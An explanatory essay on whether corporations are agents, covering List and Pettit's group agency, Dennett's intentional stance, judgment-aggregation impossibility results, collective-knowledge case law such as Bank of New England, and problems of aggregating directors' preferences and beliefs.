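# Corporations as agents that depend on other agents: beliefs, preferences, action and upkeep

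## What is an agent, and what is a corporation?

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, separate from the people who own it, run it and work for it. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Philosophers and lawyers also ask whether it is an agent. An agent is something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts on both. The question is awkward because a corporation has no body and can act only through others.

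Suppose a pump manufacturer sues a rival for copying one of its valves. The company's head lawyer recommends the suit, the chief executive approves it, an outside lawyer drafts the complaint and a clerk files it. The philosopher Christian List (2023) points out in *Do group agents have free will?* that when a corporation goes to court, the plaintiff in law is the corporation, not its managers, employees or shareholders. The chief executive cannot keep the damages, and the case continues if she resigns.

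A sceptic can accept all of this and still hold that "the company sued" is shorthand for what several individuals did. Whether the sceptic is right depends on what it takes to be an agent and what a corporation is.

### Three conditions for agency

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed a theory of group agency together, work with a deliberately thin definition. As List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives it, an intentional agent is an entity in some environment that meets at least three conditions:

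- It has representational states, which encode how things are. These are its beliefs.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. These are its desires, goals or preferences.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in the light of those beliefs.

In List's example, he wants to drink some tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen, and goes there. The belief and the desire together explain why he goes and why going is sensible. With the same desire but without that belief, he might have gone to a shop instead.

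A system much simpler than a person can meet these conditions. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit describes an imaginary robot six inches high, with eyes on stems, wheels and two small arms. It sits on a table strewn with bottles, and whenever a bottle is on its side, the robot rolls up to it and sets it upright. It responds reliably to fallen bottles, it does nothing when all of them are standing, and its movements serve the single purpose of keeping them that way. It fails when the lights are off, when someone shows it a photograph of a bottle, or when a bottle lies so near the edge that lifting it knocks it to the floor. Pettit does not count these failures against it, because the conditions in each case are abnormal. He requires a system to form representations and act on them reliably in normal circumstances. He concedes that it is hard to say how wide a range of circumstances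 a system must cope with to qualify as an agent.

By this standard, birds, cats and dogs are agents, but trees are not. The definition does not require consciousness, emotion or a moral sense, though humans also have these. List treats moral agency as a further, more demanding status. The definition also does not specify a material, so something made of cells or circuits can meet all three conditions, and List argues that an arrangement of people can too.

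### The intentional stance

Beliefs and goals cannot be observed directly, so an observer needs some other way to tell whether a thing has them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's material make-up. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. For example, almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

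The intentional stance goes further by treating the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. For example, someone playing against a chess computer may predict that it will leave a knight alone because taking it would lose a rook. People reason about companies in the same way. A firm that has copied another company's patented valve can expect a letter from that company, even if nobody at the firm could name anyone who works there.

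Dennett argues that a system has beliefs if the intentional strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that nothing more is required. He raises an objection himself. We could predict the behaviour of the lectern in his lecture hall by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. If prediction is enough, the lectern is a believer, and so is everything else. Dennett replies that the strategy gives us no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit.

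A thermostat is closer to the borderline between agents and other things. We can say that it believes the room is too cold, but the same device could equally well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little ties its inner state to rooms or heat. If it had more ways of sensing the cold and responding to it, fewer interpretations would be plausible. So although Dennett's criterion mentions only behaviour, in practice a thing needs a lot of internal organisation to meet it.

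He also holds that agency, by this test, is a matter of fact. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that choice doesn't determine whether it works. He imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. The point extends easily to organisations, because a company's order is the same whichever employee places it.

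List holds that if we can successfully interpret a thing as an agent, that is good evidence that it meets the three conditions, though the evidence can mislead. He rejects interpretivism, in his sense of the word, which holds that being an agent simply is being open to such interpretation. The two views will agree about most cases, but they could disagree about, say, a company whose sole owner makes every decision. Its conduct may be perfectly predictable as the pursuit of profit. An interpretivist could conclude from this that the company is an agent, whereas List would have reason to ask whether the company has any beliefs and goals or whether the observer has been predicting the owner.

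Other philosophers think that no amount of predictive success could be enough. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises Manuel Velasquez's objection that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in conscious minds. In his view, a group can have them only in an "as-if" sense, either because it resembles a person or because someone, often a lawmaker, has decreed that others should treat it like one. The three conditions don't include consciousness, so Velasquez is disputing the definition of an agent as much as any claim about companies.

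### Group agents, crowds and strikes

A group agent is an organised collective that meets the conditions for agency as a whole, not only through its individual members. Most groups are not agents. The pedestrians on a street each have a destination, but attributing a separate destination to the crowd would explain nothing more about the street.

Group agency is easier to confuse with cooperation. A strike is a collective action, in which workers together achieve something that none could achieve alone, often while each has some incentive to stay at work and leave the sacrifice to the others. Two friends carrying a sofa downstairs perform a joint action, because each intends that they do it together and adjusts his steps to the other's. People can even reason as a team, asking what would be best for "us" rather than for "me". *Do group agents have free will?* distinguishes all of these from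 group agency because the individuals remain the primary agents throughout. An organisation may still depend on such cooperation to get anything done. A trade union with officers, rules and a strike committee may be a group agent, but the strike it calls is still a collective action by its members.

On Pettit's account, a corporation differs from a market because it has a structure for making decisions, through which new evidence can change its judgments and, with them, what it goes on to do. A corporation also has spokespersons with authority to commit it. If the proper officers sign a loan agreement, disaffected shareholders cannot get the company out of it by protesting that the officers misread its intentions. Economists often describe a firm as a "nexus of contracts", and a market consists of contracts too. This invites the objection that we should take talk of a company's opinions no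 more literally than we take traders who say that the market thinks bank shares are overvalued. Pettit replies that the same reasoning would rule out animals as agents, because they consist of cells, as trees do, and trees are not agents.

On List's account, a group can be an agent even when its members are in deep and lasting conflict, as long as observers still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

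### The parts of a corporation

Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, find that business corporations share five features in all the economically important legal systems: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management by a board, and ownership by investors.

Armour and colleagues treat legal personality, the most philosophical-sounding of the five, as a convenient label for a set of practical rules. The company has its own assets, certain people have authority to make contracts in its name, and it can sue and be sued without anyone having to name its owners. The last rule was useful because, until late in the nineteenth century, a lawsuit involving an English or American partnership could require naming the individual partners or serving notice on them.

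Suppose that Ana owns a tenth of the pump company's shares and goes bankrupt. Her creditors can go after the shares, but they cannot take a tenth of the company's pumps. Lawyers call this entity shielding. If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors can take the pumps but not Ana's house, and this is limited liability. Ana can sell her shares to anyone who will buy them, subject to any restrictions on transfer, but she cannot demand her capital back. Pettit concludes from these arrangements that we cannot equate a corporation with any class of people, whereas we can equate a club with its membership, since what the club does, its membership does. A corporation's directors govern it, its shareholders invest in it, and its managers and workers are its employees.

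The details differ from place to place. In Delaware, for example, the legal home of many large American companies, any person or organisation can form a corporation under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. The charter gives the company's name, a registered address, the number of shares it may issue, the names of those setting it up, and its purpose. The stated purpose can be simply to engage in any lawful activity, so a charter can leave the company's goals almost entirely open. The corporation exists indefinitely unless the charter sets an end date. A second set of rules, the bylaws, covers matters such as the number of directors and how officers are chosen.

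Shareholders make few decisions. They elect the directors and can usually remove them by majority vote, with or without a reason. Certain major steps, such as selling substantially all of the company's assets, need approval from both the shareholders and the board. By default each share carries one vote.

Nearly everything else falls to the board of directors, which must manage the company's business or direct its management. The Delaware Code requires every director to be a natural person (a human being), so another company can found a corporation but cannot sit on its board. Under the default voting rules, five directors make a quorum on a board of nine, and if only five attend, three of them can decide for the whole board, even if the other six disagree.

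Boards meet only from time to time, so they manage mostly by appointing officers, the chief executive and other senior managers who act for the company from day to day. The bylaws or the board set the officers' titles and duties, and one officer must keep a record of the meetings. The employees below them do most of the work. In Delaware they have no vote on the board as employees, but Germany and some other countries require large companies to give them board seats. Directors, officers and employees are the corporation's members in the sense that matters for its agency, because they fill the roles through which it decides and acts. Shareholders, as shareholders, supply money and votes.

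Suing a rival, as the company did over the valve, is ordinarily a business decision, so it belongs to the board or to officers with authority from the board, and the shareholders need not hear of it beforehand. List separates three roles that people can play in a corporate act. Some enact it, as the chief executive did when she gave the instruction. Others authorise it, as directors do, and others designed the organisation that produced it, perhaps decades earlier. All of them contributed to the lawsuit, but the plaintiff is the corporation itself.

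Still, a corporation's legal status does not settle whether it is an agent in the philosophical sense. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A newborn child has legal personhood but not legal agency. A company that has been registered but has no directors and has made no decisions is also a legal person, but it would be odd to ask what it believes.

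Perpetual existence is likewise a legal status, and a corporation that has it still has to pay rent and replace engineers who retire. This matters because some theorists add self-maintenance as a further mark of agency, meaning that a system must, by its own activity, renew the parts and conditions it needs to keep existing.

Can the pump company believe something that none of its members believes? Where do its preferences come from, if its charter permits any lawful purpose and its members want different things? In what sense does it act, when people sign every document and make every delivery? And does it keep itself going, or do people do that for it?

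## Can a corporation believe what none of its members believes?

The pump company's board has to decide whether to fit a safety guard to a press in its factory. The three directors agree that the company should install the guard (S) if, and only if, three premises all hold: the danger is serious (P), the guard works (Q) and the company can bear the cost (R). *Do group agents have free will?* describes a board in this position, where each director rejects a different premise:

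| | Serious danger (P) | Guard works (Q) | Bearable cost (R) | Install (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, since anyone who rejects a premise should also reject the guard. But the majority's views are inconsistent, because two of the three directors accept each premise while all three oppose the guard that the premises together require.

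### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Under the premise-based procedure, the directors vote on P, Q and R, then deduce S from the results. All three premises pass, so the company installs the guard. The company officially judges that it should have the guard, though no director agrees. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the directors vote only on S and reject it, so the company does not install the guard.

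The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first noticed this conflict in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes one of their cases, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that there was a breach. A vote on liability clears the defendant by two to one, but separate votes on the two points make him liable. Even if S is a decision about what to do rather than a belief, the case shows that the problem also affects judgments about what is true, because a court that holds someone liable is making a finding about him.

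The premise-based procedure can override the directors on the question they met to settle, even when they are unanimous. It also requires them to agree on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit find no independent criterion for identifying them. A director who is certain that the guard is a waste of money may infer from this that one of the premises must be false. List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, adds that when earlier judgments bind later ones, whoever sets the order of the questions can influence the answers. Directors may also vote insincerely on a premise to get the outcome they want.

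The conclusion-based procedure leaves the company with a decision but no reasons for it. Suppose the press injures a worker and a safety inspector asks whether the company thought the danger was serious. The board never formed a view, and if it now adopts the majority's opinion on each premise, it concedes every step of the argument for installing the guard.

A group can have the same problem even if it never votes on all the questions at once. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier promises bear on the answer. A company similarly accumulates commitments through its minutes, contracts and public statements.

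### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can solve this problem while keeping certain attractive features of majority voting.

They consider a group of at least two people who judge a set of propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". Each person's judgments are complete (she accepts every proposition or its denial), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts any proposition in the set that follows from others she accepts). The question is whether some rule can always turn the members' judgments into a group judgment with these same properties while meeting three conditions:

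- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of judgments by members who are rational in this sense.
- **Anonymity:** every member counts equally, so if two members swapped their judgments, the result would stay the same.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

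The theorem is that no such rule exists. Anonymity and systematicity together make the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on how many members support it, so if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both.

Suppose that one member accepts both P and Q, a second accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. P and Q each have two supporters, and so does the denial of "P and Q", which the second and third members accept. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, since P and Q together entail "P and Q". If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the denial. But "P and Q" entails P, which the group has also rejected.

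The argument extends to any larger odd number of members. We add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, so each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. With an even number, the members can split equally over "P and Q", and the group must then accept both that proposition and its denial, or accept neither. Since the proof does not assume majority voting, it also rules out a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule and a rule under which the minority wins.

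List and Pettit concede that systematicity is the most controversial of the three conditions, since it is not obvious why a board should decide whether to buy a guard in the same way as it decides whether the guard works. But later results suggest that the difficulty does not come from one badly chosen condition. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the 2002 theorem as the first of a long list. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees, whose work List summarises, showed that if only anonymity is dropped, the only rules left are dictatorships, under which the group always adopts one fixed member's judgments. Dietrich and List (2005), in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, proved a version that replaces systematicity with a condition they call unbiasedness.

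Majority voting can produce an inconsistent result whenever the agenda contains three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were removed. P, Q, R and the denial of S are an example, given what the directors have agreed.

### Which ways out produce a belief that nobody holds?

A group that wants coherent judgments has to relax at least one requirement. The choice matters because, under most of the alternatives, the pump company has no belief that every director rejects.

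The directors could keep talking until their opinions fall into a suitable pattern, which means giving up universal domain. Majority voting is safe if we can line the members up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, so the group is consistent if she is. The three directors cannot form such a line now, because each is alone in rejecting one premise and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. If discussion changes their opinions enough for them to form one, the company will believe what its middle director believes.

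Giving up anonymity could mean letting one person decide, so that the company's judgments are that person's. List and Pettit think many corporations have a milder arrangement, in which the directors have implicit authority to keep the body as a whole coherent, though the shareholders can revolt.

A third option is to give up completeness and deductive closure by requiring a large majority before the company accepts anything. For the guard, List's formula requires a majority of more than three-quarters. If more than three-quarters of a board accepted each of P, Q, R and the denial of S, fewer than a quarter would reject each one, so at least one director would have to accept all four, which no consistent director can do. On a board of three, this means unanimity. The directors all agree only in opposing the guard, so the company rejects it and forms no view about the danger, the device or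 the cost. On a larger board, a small minority could prevent the company from reaching a view on almost anything.

The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the board votes on some propositions and deduces another. List also describes rules that relax systematicity in a different way. They count the propositions on which a consistent set of judgments differs from each member's judgments, and choose the set with the lowest total. If the company installs the guard and accepts all three premises, it differs from each director on two propositions, for a total of six. If it adopts any one director's opinions, the total is only four. The three directors' sets of opinions therefore tie, and however the board breaks the tie, the company ends up with one director's opinions.

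Finally, a group could tolerate inconsistency or refuse to draw out the consequences of its judgments. List and Pettit reject both options, because such judgments could hardly guide action.

The theorem shows that no method of counting members' votes on each question separately can guarantee a coherent view. It does not prove that companies hold beliefs that all their members reject, but the premise-based procedure, one of the available remedies, can produce such a belief.

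### What the company's view depends on

One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second also differs. If a company's beliefs supervene on facts about its members, those beliefs cannot change unless something about the members changes. This leaves open which facts about the members matter.

A company's view on a question can depend on more than its members' views on that same question. If a second board's three directors all think the guard effective and affordable but the danger trivial, they will all reject S, as the first board did. Yet under the premise-based procedure, the first company installs the guard and the second does not.

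In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit (2006) conclude that the relation between a group's judgments and its members' judgments must be "setwise" instead of "proposition-wise". The company's judgment on S depends on the members' whole sets of connected judgments. Someone who knows the board's procedure can therefore work out what the company thinks by asking each director about P, Q and R as well as the guard, but not by asking about the guard alone.

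The first board's opinions would produce the opposite result under the conclusion-based procedure, so the facts that fix a company's beliefs must include how its members behave as well as what they think. List allows for this in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* under the name "holistic supervenience". He compares it to the relation between mind and brain on the view that a person's beliefs depend entirely on her neurons, even though no belief reduces to a corresponding neural state.

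The comparison is limited because directors, unlike neurons, have opinions about the matter being decided. If they see that the company is about to buy a guard that none of them wants, they can reopen the question and vote down a premise. Until they do, the purchasing staff order the guard, the accountant sets aside the money and the factory manager stops the press so that someone can fit it. We have to cite the company's judgment to explain these actions, because no director's opinion would explain them.

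### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

Many claims about what a group believes do not imply that the group is an agent. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that such claims are always an indirect way of talking about members. On his account, "the working class is determined to resist a law" means that all or most workers are. List accepts this for what he calls aggregate attitudes, summaries of what individuals think. If a survey finds that most of the pump company's employees consider the press dangerous, that is an aggregate belief.

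Prices can also express aggregate beliefs. If a bet that pays a dollar when a candidate wins trades at 60 cents, we can read the price as a collective estimate that she has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Traders' talk of what the market thinks can therefore be informative, but the resulting opinions may well be inconsistent with one another.

An attitude is common when every member holds it, believes that every other member holds it, believes that every other member believes this of the rest, and so on. Common beliefs help people coordinate. A chief executive's authority, for example, depends on them, because employees would have little reason to follow her instructions if they doubted that their colleagues recognised her as chief executive.

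People can also be wrong about what others think. List cites a survey suggesting that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. A company's employees could make a similar mistake. If every engineer privately doubts a launch date but assumes the others are confident in it, they may all vote for it. The company then plans around a date that none of them believes in, even though the vote was unanimous and the board had no inconsistency to resolve.

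A corporate attitude, in contrast, belongs to the group itself as an agent. List defines beliefs and desires by their role in guiding action, so a company's belief may consist of an arrangement of people and processes. Corporate attitudes must be at least roughly coherent, or nobody could use them to explain what the company does. But the members need not share them or even know about them. For example, a company may act on a chemist's report that most of its staff have never read.

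### Beliefs that no vote produces

Companies never vote on most of what they take to be true. In *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984), the philosopher Peter French explained corporate decisions through what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, which has two parts. An organisational chart sets out the company's positions and their powers over one another. A set of rules, including the company's basic policies, determines when a decision by people in those positions counts as the corporation's own.

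Suppose the pump company's policy is to replace any valve that fails more than once in a thousand tests. A technician records the failures, a quality manager compares them with the limit, and a plant director signs an order withdrawing the valve. The company now treats the valve as unsafe. The technician may have had no opinion about its safety, and the plant director may privately think the limit too strict. The judgment is the company's because people in the right positions reached it by following the company's policy. If the technician had instead told a friend at lunch that the valve was dangerous, that alone would not have made this the company's view.

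Kendy Hess goes further, arguing in a passage quoted in *Do group agents have free will?* that a company's beliefs and desires need have no connection with what its members believe or want about the same matters. Members sometimes create a corporate belief deliberately, as when a board votes. They can also do it unknowingly, "going through the motions of doing their jobs", when none of them can see the commitment their combined work creates.

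Imagine that a foundry supplying the pump company used to deliver late. The company's manual requires buyers to order castings six weeks early, the planners add two weeks to every schedule, and the sales staff quote long delivery times. The people who wrote these rules have left, and nobody now at the company has any opinion about the foundry. Yet an outsider could predict much of what the company does by supposing that it believes the foundry is unreliable.

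Ordering early may be only a habit left over from a belief. On Pettit's account of agency, a system has to form its representations reliably in normal circumstances. If the foundry has been punctual for ten years and the company still orders six weeks early, its routines no longer track the foundry's punctuality. The case for calling it a belief is stronger if a clerk compares promised and actual delivery dates each quarter and adjusts the ordering date by a formula. The company's conduct then changes with the evidence, even if the clerk never considers what the figures imply about the foundry. A routine that no one person fully knows can therefore amount to a corporate belief, but only if it includes a way of correcting itself.

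### Collective knowledge in court

Courts face a practical version of this question when an offence requires knowledge and the relevant information is scattered among a company's employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (Bownes, 1987), a federal appeals court approved adding together what different employees know. This "collective knowledge" doctrine is one of several legal rules for attributing individuals' knowledge to a company.

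American banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough visited the same bank branch, handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena. To convict the bank of wilfully failing to report them, the jury had to find that the bank knew of its duty to do so.

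The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of everything its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would allow a jury to convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge when they divide work, so a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information.

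The judge did not pool the employees' intentions in the same way. The jury also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. On the second point, she told the jurors to consider the bank's policies, its efforts to inform staff about the law and its checks on whether they complied.

Pooled knowledge differs from the board's belief about the guard because the directors' procedure combines their judgments on P, Q and R into a conclusion on which the company acts. If three bank employees each know a third of a rule and nobody puts the parts together, the bank behaves as if it did not know the rule. By List's definition, it is hard to see what state of the bank could count as a belief that it must file a report. The doctrine is easier to defend as a rule about responsibility, since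 without it a company could protect itself by keeping each employee's knowledge incomplete. Flagrant indifference fits the philosophical account better, because it concerns how the organisation gathers information and responds to it.

The case is weak evidence that a company can know what no employee knows. Bownes describes testimony that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed nothing because McDonough was "a good customer". An internal memo had also told branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. The jury still acquitted both head tellers of aiding and abetting the failure to report. It also acquitted McDonough and convicted only the bank.

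Another appeals court later refused to apply the doctrine under a different statute, the False Claims Act, which penalises fraudulent claims for government money. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials. The government accused it of seeking payment while concealing that it also worked for companies with an interest in the subject. The government had to prove that SAIC knowingly submitted false claims. The statute defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge.

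The D.C. Circuit (2010) held that this standard excludes collective knowledge. The government must show that the contractor knew both that it was breaking its obligation and that the obligation mattered to the decision to pay. Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) reports that the court objected to the jury instruction because it let the government prove a guilty state of mind by assembling "scraps of innocent knowledge" from various officials. The court threw out a $6.49 million verdict and ordered a new trial (Gibson Dunn, 2011).

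This ruling did not overturn the bank's case, which came from a different appeals court and concerned a different statute. The court in the bank's case worried that a company might escape liability by dividing knowledge among its staff, while the court in SAIC's case worried that a law against fraud might come to punish accidents and ordinary breaches of contract. An article in the National Law Review predicted that later disputes under the False Claims Act would depend on companies' systems, structures and processes. The jurors in the bank's case already had to consider these when they decided whether the bank was flagrantly indifferent.

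## Where do a corporation's preferences come from?

A company that knows its machine press is dangerous has a reason to act only if it also wants something, such as fewer injuries or lower insurance bills. Such goals come from several sources.

A charter that permits any lawful activity does little to determine a corporation's preferences, but some charters are narrower. If the founders had limited the pump company to making pumps for hospitals, later boards would have to keep to that purpose until the company amended its charter.

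Directors' duties narrow the choice a little more. In Delaware, directors owe duties of care and loyalty, which lawyers generally take to mean that the board of a business corporation should serve its shareholders' long-run interests. A director who arranges to sell the factory cheaply to her cousin breaches her duty. But courts rarely overrule an honest and informed business decision, so the board is largely free to decide whether a second factory would serve the shareholders better than a dividend. If shareholders who want larger dividends elect a majority of the board, the company's priorities can change within a week, even though its charter and employees stay the same.

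Most people inside a company encounter its goals as budgets and targets. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (Huffman, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes the bonuses that a large American car manufacturer offered its dealers, which are independent companies. Each dealer's monthly goal was its sales in the same month of the previous year. Under the more generous of two contracts in 2017, a dealer earned $200 a car for reaching between 100 and 106 per cent of the goal, and $500 a car for reaching between 106 and 120 per cent. The higher rate applied to all the month's sales, including those below the threshold. A dealer with a goal of 100 cars would earn $21,000 for selling 105 cars and $53,500 for selling 107. If it has sold 105 near the end of the month, it has good reason to sell two more, even at a loss. The manufacturer's contract created that goal, which appears in no charter.

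These sources can conflict, and even directors who agree on their duties may disagree about how to fulfil them. The obvious way to settle such disagreements is to vote.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

Suppose the pump company has $10 million to spend. It can build a factory, buy a rival or pay a dividend, and the three directors rank the options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
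|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Factory | Rival | Dividend |
| Director 2 | Rival | Dividend | Factory |
| Director 3 | Dividend | Factory | Rival |

Two of the three directors prefer the factory to the rival, two prefer the rival to the dividend, and two prefer the dividend to the factory. Each director has a clear ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

An agent with such preferences has no best option, because it would prefer something else to whatever it chose. Others could also exploit it. The company would pay a small fee to exchange the dividend for the rival, another to exchange the rival for the factory, and a third to exchange the factory for the dividend, leaving it with the option it started with and less money.

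Boards can hide the cycle by voting on two options at a time and dropping the loser. If the factory faces the rival first, the factory wins and then loses to the dividend. If the rival faces the dividend first, the rival wins and then loses to the factory. If the dividend faces the factory first, the dividend wins and then loses to the rival. Whichever option enters last wins, so the person who sets the order of voting decides how the company spends its money. List reports that the political scientist William Riker argued from problems of this kind that there is no such thing as the will of the people apart from the voting procedure used to produce it.

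A different voting rule will not remove the problem entirely. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. He required that the group rank one option above another whenever every member does, and that its ranking of any two options depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules meeting both requirements are dictatorships, in which the group always shares one fixed member's strict preferences. List and Pettit proved a closely related theorem about judgments half a century later.

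As with judgments, the difficulty disappears if the members' opinions form a suitable pattern. Suppose the board is deciding only how much to spend on research, and each director likes an amount less the further it is from her favourite. If the favourites are $1 million, $2 million and $5 million, the median, $2 million, beats any other amount in a majority vote. List notes that, under plausible assumptions, choosing the median also gives members no reason to misstate their views. The director who wants $5 million gains nothing by asking for $50 million, since the median would still be $2 million. But if the option with the most votes wins, a director whose favourite has no chance may do better to vote for the front-runner she dislikes less.

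Building a factory, buying a rival and paying a dividend do not lie on any such scale. Many boards instead avoid the cycle by voting only on whether to accept a single proposal from the chief executive. The company's preferences may then be coherent, but largely because one person has chosen what the directors vote on.

### Combining beliefs with values

So far the directors have disagreed about what they want. In most business decisions, people also disagree about what will happen. The standard theory of rational choice combines wants and predictions in a single measure, expected value. For each option, an agent multiplies the value it places on each possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome, then adds up the results. It picks the option with the highest total.

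Suppose that two directors must decide whether to launch a new pump. If a proposed water regulation passes, the buyers will mostly be cities, and if it fails, they will mostly be farms. The first director wants the company to become a supplier to cities and thinks that a future in farming would ruin it. The second thinks the opposite. They also disagree about the regulation's chances:

| | Chance it passes | Value of launch if it passes | Value if it fails | Expected value |
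|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | 0.8 | +8 | −10 | +4.4 |
| Director 2 | 0.2 | −10 | +8 | +4.4 |
| Board, averaging both | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first director's expected value from launching is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, and the second's is the same with the outcomes reversed. Not launching is worth zero to both, so both favour launching. But if the board averages their values, the launch is worth −1 whether the regulation passes or fails, so the board should reject it however it combines their probabilities.

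Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that the problem is general. They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. A group can meet these conditions only if one member dictates its beliefs.

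Unequal weights can make the board favor the launch, but they don't guarantee that it will favor a launch every director favors. If the first director's probabilities and values each count for nine-tenths of the average, the board gives the regulation a 0.74 chance of passing and expects about +2.5 from the launch. If the stakes were +10 and −39 instead of +8 and −10, each director would still expect a gain of 0.2, but the board, with the same weights, would expect a loss of about 5.1.

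The economist Philippe Mongin reached a similar result in 1995. As Dietrich summarises it in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021), a group whose members have different beliefs cannot both maximise expected value and always respect the members' unanimous preferences.

### Does agreement for opposite reasons count?

One response is to give up the demand that a group must always follow its members when they agree. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue for this with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing and dying at −5, so he should fight only if his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83 per cent. Both want to fight because each is at least 85 per cent sure he will win. They cannot both be right, and if they had similar beliefs there would be no duel.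 Gilboa and colleagues, like Mongin, call such agreement "spurious unanimity", because the men agree to fight only by disagreeing about both who will win and who should win.

They therefore require only that if all members agree on the probabilities involved and are indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that this weaker condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of theirs. Averaging becomes possible again, and the board may reject the launch. The condition does not fix the weights, so a rule that gives one person all the weight also satisfies it.

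A board resembles a panel of experts in some ways, and there is also an argument for averaging its members' views. Gilboa and colleagues cite the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who noticed that every expert on a panel might prefer one option while their averaged probabilities and values favour another. Raiffa thought the average was the better guide.

There is also a case for respecting the directors' agreement. Investors often trade because they disagree about whether a share will rise or fall, and few people think this a reason to stop them. But the directors are betting with the company's money rather than their own, and since they disagree so much about the regulation, at least one of them is badly misjudging its chances. If they explained their reasons to each other, they might well decide to wait until the regulation had passed or failed.

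Ordinary board procedure does not require that conversation, so the launch goes ahead once both directors vote for it. An outsider could explain the decision by supposing that the company expects the regulation to pass and wants to sell to cities, or that it expects the regulation to fail and wants to sell to farms. Neither explanation would help the outsider predict that the directors will deadlock when the board has to decide where to open a sales office. A company can act on a unanimous vote without having any settled belief or goal that would explain the action.

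Dietrich raises a further difficulty, which is that a group's decision can depend on whether it averages its members' probabilities before or after they learn something. In his version of the duel, the second man might have a superior weapon, and both men then learn that he does not. If the group averages their original probabilities and then updates on the news, it puts the first man's chance of winning at 83 per cent. If each man updates first and the group averages afterwards, the figure is 72 per cent. Given the group's averaged values, it should favour the duel at 83 per cent and oppose it at 72 per cent. A company that decided this way could reverse a plan merely because its directors had read a report before the meeting instead of after it.

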